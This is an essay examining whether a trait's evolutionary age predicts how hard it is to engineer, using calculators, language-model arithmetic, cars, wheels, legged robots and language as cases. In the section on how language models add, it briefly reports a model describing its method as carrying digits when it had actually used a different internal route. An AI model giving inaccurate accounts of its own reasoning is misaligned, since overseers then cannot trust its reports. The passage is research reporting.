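Arithmetic has so few rules that inventors could build them in metal. Blaise Pascal made an adding machine in 1642 that had a wheel for each digit and a mechanism that carried to the next wheel. Gottfried Leibniz spent decades on a machine that could also multiply, by adding repeatedly, though he had trouble getting it to carry. The Curta, a hand-cranked calculator from 1948 that fits in a palm, has about 600 parts. The Intel 4004, a processor chip from 1971 designed for a Japanese desk calculator, has about 2,300 transistors. The H100, a chip that roughly matches a brain by Erdil's estimate, has 80 billion transistors.

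### Equally recent, but much harder

Pupils in Babylonian scribal schools copied out both multiplication tables and stories about Gilgamesh. As written skills, arithmetic and literature are about the same age, so natural selection has had equally little time to work on either. By about 1700 inventors had machines that could multiply, but nobody had one that could write a passable story until the 2020s. Trait age therefore can't explain the three-century gap. A better explanation is that multiplication has a short, complete set of rules, and nobody has found such a set for writing a good story.

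A defender of the age rule could reasonably reply that storytelling is much older than writing. The scribes were only recording something people had done for tens of thousands of years, and storytelling draws on a command of language and an understanding of other people that are older still. But arithmetic is also older than writing.

### How old is arithmetic?

*Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (Núñez, 2017) reviews studies showing that horses, dogs, black bears, some birds and fish can compare two groups of items and pick the larger one. At six months, human babies can tell 8 things from 16, but not 8 from 12. People recognise amounts up to about four at a glance, almost without error. Above that they estimate, and their accuracy depends on the ratio between the amounts, not the difference. Many animals show the same pattern.

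Some animals can even add in this approximate way. *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students* (2007) describes an experiment in which two monkeys and 14 students did the same task on a touch screen. They saw a set of dots and, after a short delay, another. They then had to choose which of two arrays had as many dots as the two sets together. The monkeys' performance was comparable to the students'.

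This sense of quantity has no single age, because brains that can judge the number of items in a set evolved repeatedly and independently. *Evolution of cognitive and neural solutions enabling numerosity judgements* (Nieder, 2018) explains this convergent evolution by comparing macaques with carrion crows, whose ancestors separated more than 300 million years ago.

Arithmetic is either a few thousand years old or far older, depending on whether judging quantities counts as an early form of it. Núñez thinks it doesn't. He compares arithmetic to snowboarding, which relies on balance and vision, both of which evolved. In his view, a fish that picks the larger shoal is no more an early mathematician than a crawling baby is an early snowboarder. Exact numbers also need symbols and a culture that has a use for counting. The animal that has come closest is Sheba, a chimpanzee who learned some simple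 sums with the digits 1, 2 and 3 after years of training. Nieder (2020) disagrees with Núñez, arguing that a basic understanding of number is innate and that symbolic arithmetic is rooted in an ancient brain system for representing quantities.

Whether the calculator supports the age rule depends on how old arithmetic is. If arithmetic is a cultural invention, as Núñez describes it, then it is young and easy to build, as the rule predicts. If it is a late form of an ancient number sense, then the calculator is a counterexample, because Pascal mechanised an old ability with a few wheels. Núñez's description seems to fit the calculator better, because a monkey can't tell by estimating whether 23 × 78 is 1,794 or 1,795. But a forecaster has to choose a description before anyone has built the machine, which in this case would have meant settling a question that psychologists still disagree about.

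The rule fails even under the older description. A monkey that picks the branch with more fruit has to distinguish the fruit from the leaves and compare the amounts. Machines were poor at distinguishing objects until the 2010s, but comparing two numbers is one of the simplest operations a chip performs. An animal needs both abilities to make the choice, so they are presumably about equally old. As with communication, one old ability includes a part that is hard for machines and a part that is trivial.

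### A calculator made of blocks

People are surprisingly bad at this, given how much computation the brain performs. Erdil's lowest estimate is 10¹⁴ operations per second. By that estimate, someone who works through the 300 steps at one per second takes five minutes, and their brain performs a hundred trillion operations for each step.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested how this could happen in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a block-building video game. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one inside the game. Her calculator performs only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. Perhaps the brain is so specialised for things like swinging through trees that it can do arithmetic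 only in a similarly roundabout way.

Alexander was trying to explain why people differ so much at chess. Weak players might be running a slow emulation, while strong players might have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. He immediately saw that driving was a problem for this explanation. Driving consists of recognising objects and steering around them, which the brain's hardware should be good at, yet self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. That suggested people also vary widely at tasks that need no emulation.

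The objection matters less for arithmetic, which hardly anyone does well without long practice. But the picture explains only why multiplication is hard for people, not why it is easy for machines. People presumably also play chess using abilities that evolved for other purposes, yet a strong chess program took about forty years to build. The calculator was easy to build because arithmetic needs only a short list of rules, which the girl in the story had to know before she could place any blocks.

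### How language models add

Language models make a good second test because they also do arithmetic indirectly. The chips that run them carry out hundreds of trillions of multiplications and additions every second, but a model can't use these operations directly to add two numbers it is given. It has to use a method it learned in training, which is made up of the chip's operations.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They made a copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, followed which parts influenced the answer, and tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in the original. The model uses two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that finds only its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 ends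 in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People explain addition this way in the text it was trained on, but the model had used a different method.

The part of the model that handles 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. They warn that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this may be one of the clearer examples.

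Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models of moderate size and found that they store numbers in the shape of a helix, like the thread of a screw. Position along the helix shows how large a number is. Position around it repeats, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so each number a also has an angle of 360° × a/T for each period T. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59 this gives:

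- T = 10: 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, so the last digit is 5
- T = 100: 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, so the last two digits are 95

Removing the helix from a model's internal state damaged its addition about as much as removing the whole state at that point. The helix explained less on some other tasks, including whole-number division, so the models probably store numbers in other ways as well. The models were also less reliable at addition than Pascal's mechanical calculator, with accuracies of 77%, 81% and 98% on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

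The two studies describe the process differently, but both found one component that tracks rough size and another that repeats every ten numbers. Something similar shows up in multiplication mistakes. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave several small models 16,991 products to work out in a single step. One model got 44% of them wrong, but its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models from two other families didn't show this odd-or-even pattern, so it doesn't hold for networks in general.

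### How well models calculate without tools

Models that help with research mathematics were still getting long sums wrong in 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of that year to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from lining up the numbers wrongly, carrying when a column came to 9, or failing to carry when it came to 10. The carrying mistakes seemed to occur independently, each with the same small probability, as in the example of the person who is right 99% of the time.

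Models do arithmetic much better if they can write out their working. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that leading models multiplied very poorly without extended reasoning. On average, none got more than 60% of the digits right before its first mistake. They improved only when they reasoned at length, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't check whether they used one.

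Newer models have nearly closed the gap. In an informal test by the programmer sanand0 (2025), *LLM Mental Math*, no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every problem right, including that one. Mohsenvand set a harder test that autumn, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits:

| Model | Correct answers out of 220 |
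|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model inside Sketchpad, on its own | 23 |

The three large models got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Those mistakes suggest that they computed the answers themselves, although a model can also miscopy a calculator's answer, as Bie and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro do. The most informative result is in the bottom row, where the small model went from 23 correct answers to 220 after Mohsenvand trained it on the 2,446 cases and gave it a sheet to work on.

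### One task, several levels of difficulty

Small changes in how a network learns can have an equally large effect. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to multiply two four-digit numbers. A network trained only on problems and answers got fewer than 1% right, and a larger one did no better. The researchers then trained a network of the same small size on examples that included the intermediate steps, and gradually removed the steps until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got 100% right.

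Researchers had generally blamed carrying, because a digit at one end of a number can affect a digit at the other end. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged the problem on a grid, so that each step involves only neighbouring squares, and trained a network with 321 parameters for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six binary digits. The network then correctly multiplied every pair Wei tried, with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,200 decimal digits).

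This is impressive, but Wei had done some of the work in advance. The grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, and the training examples showed the correct next step, so the network only had to learn how to shift, add and carry. The network also had to suit the layout. Five other kinds of network, given the same grid and examples, learned the single step perfectly but failed on long numbers, where they had to repeat it many times.

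The difficulty of a task therefore depends on the method used. Multiplication is easy for wheels and transistors that apply the rules directly, hard for a network that must produce the answer in one step, and easy for a similar network with better training or room to write out its steps. From a trait's age, a forecaster can at most learn something about the method animals use, which is not the method a calculator uses.

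### From sums to theorems

The calculator is also a poor guide to the rest of mathematics. Proving new theorems is at least as recent as written arithmetic, so by the age rule it should have been about as easy to automate. Machines could add in 1642 but did not start solving the most famous open problems until 2026.

Skill at arithmetic also doesn't bring other mathematical skills with it, even within a single language model. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested several models on bare number tasks and on school word problems. Gemini 3, with its reasoning set to the minimum, did best on number tasks of ordinary length, getting 92.5% right, while GPT-5.4 got 76.6%. On the word problems, Gemini 3 got 26.4% and GPT-5.4 got 96.8%. Sketchpad shows the same separation. Mohsenvand trained a version that could hold a conversation and use the sheet when it needed an exact answer. That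 version scored 5.8 percentage points lower on new word problems than the original model.

To solve a word problem, someone has to decide which numbers to multiply, and the rules of multiplication don't help with that. Research is even further from arithmetic, because a mathematician has to decide what is worth proving and which ideas might lead to a proof. A forecaster who saw a desk calculator in 1971 and concluded that mathematics must be easy for machines, because humans developed it so recently, would have been wrong for about half a century.

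## What does the car show?

Arithmetic fits the age rule, at least if it counts as a recent invention, but running does not. Four-limbed animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years, and for most of that time slow ones were likely to starve or be eaten. Speed on land therefore meets both of Erdil's conditions for a highly optimised ability, great age and steady selection pressure. Under the rule, it should have been among the last things engineers managed to build.

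Karl Benz's motor car, patented in 1886, reached about 16 km/h, so a fit person could outrun it. By 1904 the racing driver Louis Rigolly had driven a petrol car at more than 160 km/h, faster than the cheetah, the fastest land animal, which reaches roughly 100 km/h.

Eighteen years understates how long the work took, because Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam wagon was already moving at walking pace in 1769, and Benz also inherited the wheel, the carriage and the road. But the age rule only ranks abilities, so the order in which machines achieved them matters more than how long each took. Machines could outrun every land animal about half a century before any could prove a theorem, although running is hundreds of millions of years older. The rule therefore fails badly here if it is read as a claim about speed.

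### Doing without the leg

A running leg has to swing forward, stop and swing back at every stride, and each reversal takes force. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates this force for a four-legged robot running at 10 metres per second. When the thigh changes direction, the hip needs a turning force of about 250 newton-metres, 2.5 times what its motor can supply. A wheel avoids this problem because it keeps turning the same way. A four-wheeled vehicle also stays upright when it stops, so its designer doesn't have to control its balance.

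Body fat holds nearly as much energy per kilogram as petrol, although people often cite concentrated fuel as an advantage of cars. In *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), the engineer Sam Burden estimates that a runner powered by metabolism would go about ten times as far on its own supplies as one powered by petrol, and nearly a hundred times as far as one powered by batteries. He adds that this advantage disappears once there are filling stations along the way. The car's advantages are an engine that burns fuel very fast and an industry that drills for oil, refines it and delivers the fuel.

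An animal also has to build itself from a single cell and stay alive at every stage, using materials that can form at body temperature. A car is built in a factory, so it doesn't have to work until it is finished, and its makers can use molten steel.

Cars also depend on roads. On medium to hard soil, a wheel meets five to eight times as much rolling resistance as on concrete, and on sand ten to fifteen times as much. It may also fail to climb a step higher than about 40% of its height. Engineers could have designed a vehicle for such ground, as Moravec did when he sketched his household robot, but road builders mostly changed the ground instead.

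The car is faster than a horse but does less in most other respects. A mare living on grass can cross a heap of rubble, find her own food, heal a cut and produce a foal, and a car can do none of these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, notes in Read the Sequences' *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* that people can't build a self-replicating system even the size of a butterfly. The design accumulated in a horse provides all of these abilities as well as transport, but Benz had to match only the transport.

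### Why animals have no wheels

A device missing from hundreds of millions of years of animal evolution isn't necessarily hard to make. People invented the wheel later than rope or boats, but they didn't need advanced science to do it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Salute to the Wheel*, potters in Mesopotamia were using wheels around 3500 BC, and people put them on chariots some 300 years later.

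Until 1973, biologists believed that no organism had a freely rotating part. Then Howard Berg and Robert Anderson proposed that bacteria swim by spinning the thin, corkscrew-shaped filaments on their surface, called flagella. *Rotary Nanomotors in the Rear View Mirror* (Manson, 2022) describes their evidence. A swimming *E. coli* cell trails a bundle of four to six filaments. When researchers added an antibody with two binding sites, which can tie neighbouring filaments together, the cells stopped swimming immediately. A version with one binding site thickened the filaments without tying them together, and the cells kept swimming. These results made sense if the filaments had to slide past one another as they turned. Within months, other laboratories had glued cells to a surface by a single filament and watched the whole cell spin instead.

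The motor at the base of the filament is about 45 nanometres across and takes about fifty genes to build. Armitage (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, reports that it turns about 300 times per second when protons drive it. That is 18,000 turns a minute, roughly three times as fast as a family car's engine at full power. Sodium-driven versions reach about 1,300 turns per second. Biologists have since found other molecular rotors, including ATP synthase, which turns inside human cells and makes the molecule they use for energy. According to Manson, such machines evolved independently at least three times.

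Rotation is therefore one of the oldest kinds of movement in the human body, far older than legs. Inventors built electric motors in the 1830s, about 150 years before anyone suspected that human cells contained rotary motors. An engineer who followed the age rule strictly would have expected a motor to be harder to build than a leg. However, building a 45-nanometre motor that assembles itself is a different task from building an electric one.

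To explain why rotation never evolved at the size of a cartwheel, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould emphasised the difficulty of supplying a wheel from the body. A wheel has to turn freely on its axle, so any blood vessel or nerve crossing the gap would twist. Molecules can drift across the gap in a bacterium, but Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* (1993) explains why Gould thought this works only for very small organisms. An animal ten times as long has a hundred times the surface but a thousand times the volume to feed, and drifting molecules can't keep up. His argument is strong against a wheel of living flesh but weaker against one of dead material such as horn or hair, which needs no blood. Muscles would still have to turn such a wheel through some kind of linkage.

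The biologist Richard Dawkins pointed to the lack of useful intermediate stages to explain why animals don't have wheels. Selection can arrive at an eye because a patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal a little and a shallow pit of them helps more, but half a wheel is useless. Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes his image of the wheel on the other side of "a deep valley" that natural selection can't cross. But the bacterial motor evolved even though it is also useless for swimming until most of its parts are present. Armitage notes that the motor shares its protein-export system with the needle that some bacteria use to inject other cells, so part of the machinery can be useful without rotation. Exaptation, the reuse of existing parts for a new function, could in principle have produced wheels in animals too.

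In *The American Naturalist* in 1983, the anatomist Michael LaBarbera gave the simpler answer that wheels are not much use where animals live. A six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair, and natural ground is full of obstacles that high. In water, a flexible tail can turn up to 96% of its power into thrust, compared with about 60% for a ship's propeller. Rotation is useful, and did evolve, at the scale of bacteria, for which water is so thick that they stop as soon as their motors do. Some animals roll their whole bodies where the ground allows it. *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean whose legs are too short for walking on land, crosses the hard sand of Panamanian beaches in backward somersaults.

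The history of camels gives LaBarbera some support. In the Middle East and North Africa, camels replaced wheeled transport between the second and sixth centuries AD, in societies that had used chariots for about 2,000 years. The University of Houston's *A Man with Wheels?* repeats Gould's account, in which one boy could manage six camels, whereas a single cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen. Two likely reasons for the change are the decay of Roman roads and a better camel saddle. Wheeled transport wasn't worth having on bad ground, but the same people still knew how to make wheels and went on using them for pottery and milling.

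Gould and LaBarbera may both be right, and a forecaster needn't choose between them, because a cartwright faces none of these obstacles. A wooden wheel needs no blood supply, it can sit half-finished in the workshop until somebody completes it, and a town can level the road. The absence of wheels in animals is evidence about living tissue, gradual improvement and rough terrain, but it is almost no evidence about how hard a wheel is to engineer.

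### Machines with legs

The University of Houston's piece raises the possibility that people only adopted wheels because they couldn't design legs. The dates give this some support. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev exhibited a walking machine in Paris in 1878, eight years before Benz's patent. Its linkages turned the rotation of a crank into steps, but it could not sense the ground. Engineers have been trying to cross rough ground on legs for longer than they have been building petrol cars, with far less success. But work on walking machines had far less money and far fewer customers, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in difficulty.

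In the early 1980s Marc Raibert built one-legged machines that kept their balance by hopping, and engineers at Ohio State University built a six-legged vehicle that carried a driver. Honda presented its walking humanoid ASIMO in 2000. From 1999 to 2011 the forestry company Timberjack tested six-legged tree harvesters on ground that wheeled machines could not cross. In 2013 WildCat, a four-legged robot built by Raibert's company Boston Dynamics, galloped at nearly 9 metres per second. The company has also sold a smaller robot, Spot, that can climb stairs.

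Engineers took longer to build machines that run on two legs. In 2022 Cassie, a robot from Oregon State University that is little more than a pair of legs, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds and earned a Guinness record. *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cassie's most efficient gaits closely resembled human ones across a wide range of speeds, although the robot's body is built differently.

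Progress since then has been very quick. In April 2025 Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots. Nearly 20 teams entered and six robots finished, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing*. The city also held the first World Humanoid Robot Games that summer. Both events returned in 2026:

| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
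|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |

The half-marathon winner, made by the phone company Honor, navigated autonomously. *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) reports that a remote-controlled robot from the same company finished sooner, in 48:19. But the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 57:59. Only about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. One robot fell at the start, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the winner hit a barricade near the end, fell, and needed people to help it up.

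The robots relied on roads and battery swaps, much as cars rely on roads and filling stations. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) advertises more than ten types of terrain, but the ones it names are fairly gentle: flat roads, slopes, curves and narrow sections. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded battery swaps, so the race didn't test how far the robots could go on one charge.

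In August a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). It later cut its time to 8.64. The robot took more than 50 steps, shorter and faster than the 41 Bolt took in his record race. In its 9.39-second race it waited nearly a second before moving, according to NDTV's *Faster Than Usain Bolt, Chinese Robot's 100-Metre Sprint Beats Humanity's Best*. One sports scientist estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead. The robot made up the time because its motors don't tire, and then ran into a padded wall. Gulf News' *Usain Bolt's 100m world record beaten* reports that Honor's entry finished in 9.47 seconds, collapsed and was carried off on a stretcher. People who build robots call sprinting the easy part, according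 to Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

People are also slow for mammals of their size. Tao and colleagues' 36-kilogram quadruped robot has reached 10.74 metres per second (39 km/h) outdoors, while a formula they cite, fitted to 171 species, gives about 60 km/h for a mammal of that weight. They describe it as the first legged robot to pass 10 metres per second, but their paper came out in September 2026, a month after Tiangong Ultra had averaged 11.6 metres per second over a whole race.

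### Good parts, worse runners

In 2024, Burden and four colleagues studied why animals still ran better than robots. They compared animal and robot parts in five categories: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts matched or outperformed the biological ones, according to the abstract reprinted in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*. They concluded that animals run better because their parts work together better. One of the five, Kaushik Jayaram, told CU Boulder (2024) that he found this "kind of upsetting" after 200 years of intense engineering.

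Burden's team compared whole runners less exactly than they compared parts. Burden says they had no adequate measures of agility or robustness and didn't want to embarrass colleagues by ranking their robots, so they settled for a coarse qualitative chart. Robots have since outrun people on the flat in the Beijing races, so that part of the comparison is out of date. The races give no reason to doubt the rest, since robots that struggle to start, stop and stay on their feet are short of what Burden means by agility and robustness.

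Tao and colleagues give a good example of parts working together. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fell into step, because each nudged the beam and so nudged the other. Legs that share a trunk push on each other through it in the same way. When the hip needs 2.5 times its motor's maximum, the movement of the rest of the body can supply much of the difference, provided the legs have the right weight and timing. Robot designers had usually made legs as light as possible, while cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy ones. A designer who compared motors with muscles one at a time would not have discovered how the legs' weight and timing help the hip.

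The age rule is most believable here. If selection mostly accumulated a way of fitting parts together, buying a better motor won't replace it. Such an arrangement also doesn't have to take much computation. Burden mentions a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures. The fewer than 400 that remain are enough for it to fly, find a host and infect it. Moravec measured the difficulty of movement largely by the computing power it needed. The wasp suggests that some of the difficulty lies in knowing what to build, which a faster chip doesn't help with.

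### The car without its driver

On a horse-drawn cart, both the horse and the driver watched the road. If the driver fell asleep, the horse would still keep out of the ditch and might well take him home. Benz's engine replaced the horse's pulling power but not its eyesight, so the driver had to do all the watching. Cars became faster than any animal within two decades because a person still did this part, which engineers couldn't build.

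Replacing the driver took much longer. Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich had a van driving itself along an empty motorway in 1987. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 230 kilometres of desert, and the best entrant covered less than 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, 134 years after Benz's patent.

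By 2025 Waymo was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and Baidu ran a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. These cars drive themselves in ordinary traffic, but only in areas the company has chosen and prepared for, and staff can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. So LeCun could still complain in November 2026 that nobody had a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions. Driverless cars also depend on roads in a way that Benz's did not, since lane markings, signs and traffic rules make other vehicles much easier to predict than animals in a wood.

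On a naive reading, the age rule predicts that a car should be harder to build than an automated driver, which is the reverse of what happened. Fast movement over land is ancient and engineers mastered it early, while driving is barely older than the twentieth century and took them until the twenty-first. A defender would answer that driving is a new use of a very old ability, moving among obstacles without hitting them. This is reasonable, and it makes the rule right about the driver. But the car then has to be analysed in the same way, and its engine and wheels reproduce only the propulsion in an animal's run, not the seeing and balancing. With the task divided like this, the old abilities of perception and control do turn out to be hard to build, but propulsion does not, although it is just as old.

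### Rocket cars

The least and the most intelligent people have brains of nearly the same design, so some writers infer that an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will pass the top almost at once. The AI forecaster Katja Grace rejected this inference with an analogy to cars.

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is building another car herself, and it is still slower than all of them. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, she expects hers to go fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour. But the slow cars may have a fault such as a broken fuel tank. Somebody can fix that in an afternoon, because the car already contains nearly all the design work that a fast car needs. Getting from the first car that could do two miles an hour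 to a rocket car, by contrast, took about two centuries.

People may differ in ability for a similar reason. Harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them, and the balance between the two leaves a spread of ability in the population. That spread would exist no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can be almost identical to a living one. Machines matched the intelligence of dead people long ago, and nobody took this as a sign that they would soon overtake the living. She grants that the spread would be informative if the harm from a single mutation were closely tied to the difficulty of designing one small improvement, and that a better understanding of why people differ could support a stronger conclusion. Until then, her point counts against any forecast that uses the gaps between people to estimate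 engineering difficulty, including Erdil's.

She objects to the inference, but the forecast can still come true for other reasons. The robot that won the 100 metres in 2025 took 21.50 seconds, which most healthy young adults could beat, and a year later it was faster than Bolt. Legged machines took well over a century to reach the human range and then crossed most of it in twelve months. Self-driving cars took longer to cross it. They were already between the worst human drivers and the best when Alexander wrote about them in 2017, three years before Waymo's public service began. Slow and fast runners have much the same bodies, and bad and good drivers have much the same brains, so nobody could have used the resemblance to predict which of these machines would improve quickly.

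## Does the time evolution took measure how hard the problem was?

Running evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but engineers who had wheels could ignore most of the result. The age rule also has a more basic weakness. It uses a trait's age to judge how hard the trait was to evolve, but a trait can appear late for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Perhaps no animal had a use for it earlier, or something else had to change first. A trait can also look recent because it is a small addition to much older parts.

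### Late for other reasons

According to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, an open fire needs an atmosphere with about 88% of today's oxygen level. Earth didn't reliably have that much until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through its history so far. Before then, no animal could have kept a fire alight, however clever it was. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation.

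Proving theorems came late for a different reason, which is that selection had never favoured a gift for it.

The mating call of the túngara frog shows how reuse can mislead. Hauser, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *The mystery of language evolution*, explain that the male makes a whine and sometimes adds a sound called a chuck. Females prefer calls with chucks, and one of the two hearing organs in their inner ear responds best to that sound. Females of most related species have practically the same tuning, though their males never chuck, so the tuning evolved millions of years before the chuck did. It did not evolve to help females pick out larger males, which make deeper chucks and fertilise more eggs, although that would be the obvious explanation.

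The chuck was the last part of this signalling system to evolve, so judging the system by the chuck's age leaves out the earlier parts. An engineer building the system would also need the ear.

### How old is language?

Language is the most important human ability whose age is disputed. In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that it appeared suddenly, roughly 100,000 years ago, through a single genetic mutation. Martins and Boeckx (2019) set out the reasoning in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*. The mutation supposedly gave one person an operation called Merge, which joins two units into a new unit. It can combine "the" with "book", then "bought" with "the book", and so on without limit. Berwick and Chomsky held that a brain either has Merge or lacks it, so it can't have evolved in stages, and that there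 wasn't enough time for many stages anyway.

If they are right, engineers might hope that language is one small trick. Martins and Boeckx object that a simple description of what a brain does is weak evidence of how many changes the brain needed to do it. Half-bipedalism is hard to imagine too, but nobody concludes from this that a single mutation made our ancestors walk upright.

Martins and Boeckx also doubt that Merge is a single operation. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", one clause sits inside another. Swiss German has sentences in which the links between words cross, and keeping track of crossed links takes more memory. They argue that it is logically possible for the two abilities to have evolved thousands of years apart, but don't claim that this happened. They cite a simulation, built on Berwick and Chomsky's own assumptions, in which several mutations with small benefits were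 much more likely than one with a huge benefit.

The date is no more certain. Modern humans left Africa more than once and earlier than Berwick and Chomsky's account allows, and archaeologists now credit other human species with some of the objects once taken as the first signs of the modern mind. Two years before their book came out, Berwick and Chomsky co-wrote the paper with Hauser and colleagues, which concluded that fossils and artefacts do not resolve the origins of language and that the basic questions remain "as mysterious as ever". Biologists solved the frog's case by comparing the frog with its living relatives, but no other species with language survives to compare with ours.

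Even if a single mutation enabled humans to talk 100,000 years ago, it changed a brain that could already hear, remember and recognise objects. A forecaster could use the mutation's date to estimate how far that brain was from one that could talk, but an engineer doesn't start from that brain.

### If blind evolution could do it

People also use evolution to argue that human-level AI is within reach. The philosopher David Chalmers put the case briefly: evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so people can probably produce it too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take this apart. They call one version the argument from problem difficulty, and it runs roughly as follows:

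1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was not extraordinarily hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extraordinarily hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The argument that engineers will build human-level AI before long doesn't depend on how many years evolution took. Shulman's slides describe the difficulty evolution faced as an upper bound on the difficulty for engineers, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan.

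Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence and are willing to grant the argument's last premise. They are more worried about the step from evolution to engineers. That step requires an independent reason to be optimistic about engineers, and someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't. Engineers' record gives mixed support for this optimism, because they have built machines that outrun every animal but none that can reproduce.

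The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, replaces the third premise with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the work of natural selection on a human timescale. Programmers could then breed intelligent software by letting random variants compete and copying the winners, so this version doesn't rely on human cleverness.

Both versions assume that human intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. That doesn't follow from the fact that it evolved.

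### Only the winners can look back

Suppose human-level intelligence is so improbable that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that intelligence had evolved there. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on most planets with life. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves on planets where observers evolved.

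Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so the presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The presence of intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because people couldn't have found themselves on a planet without it.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

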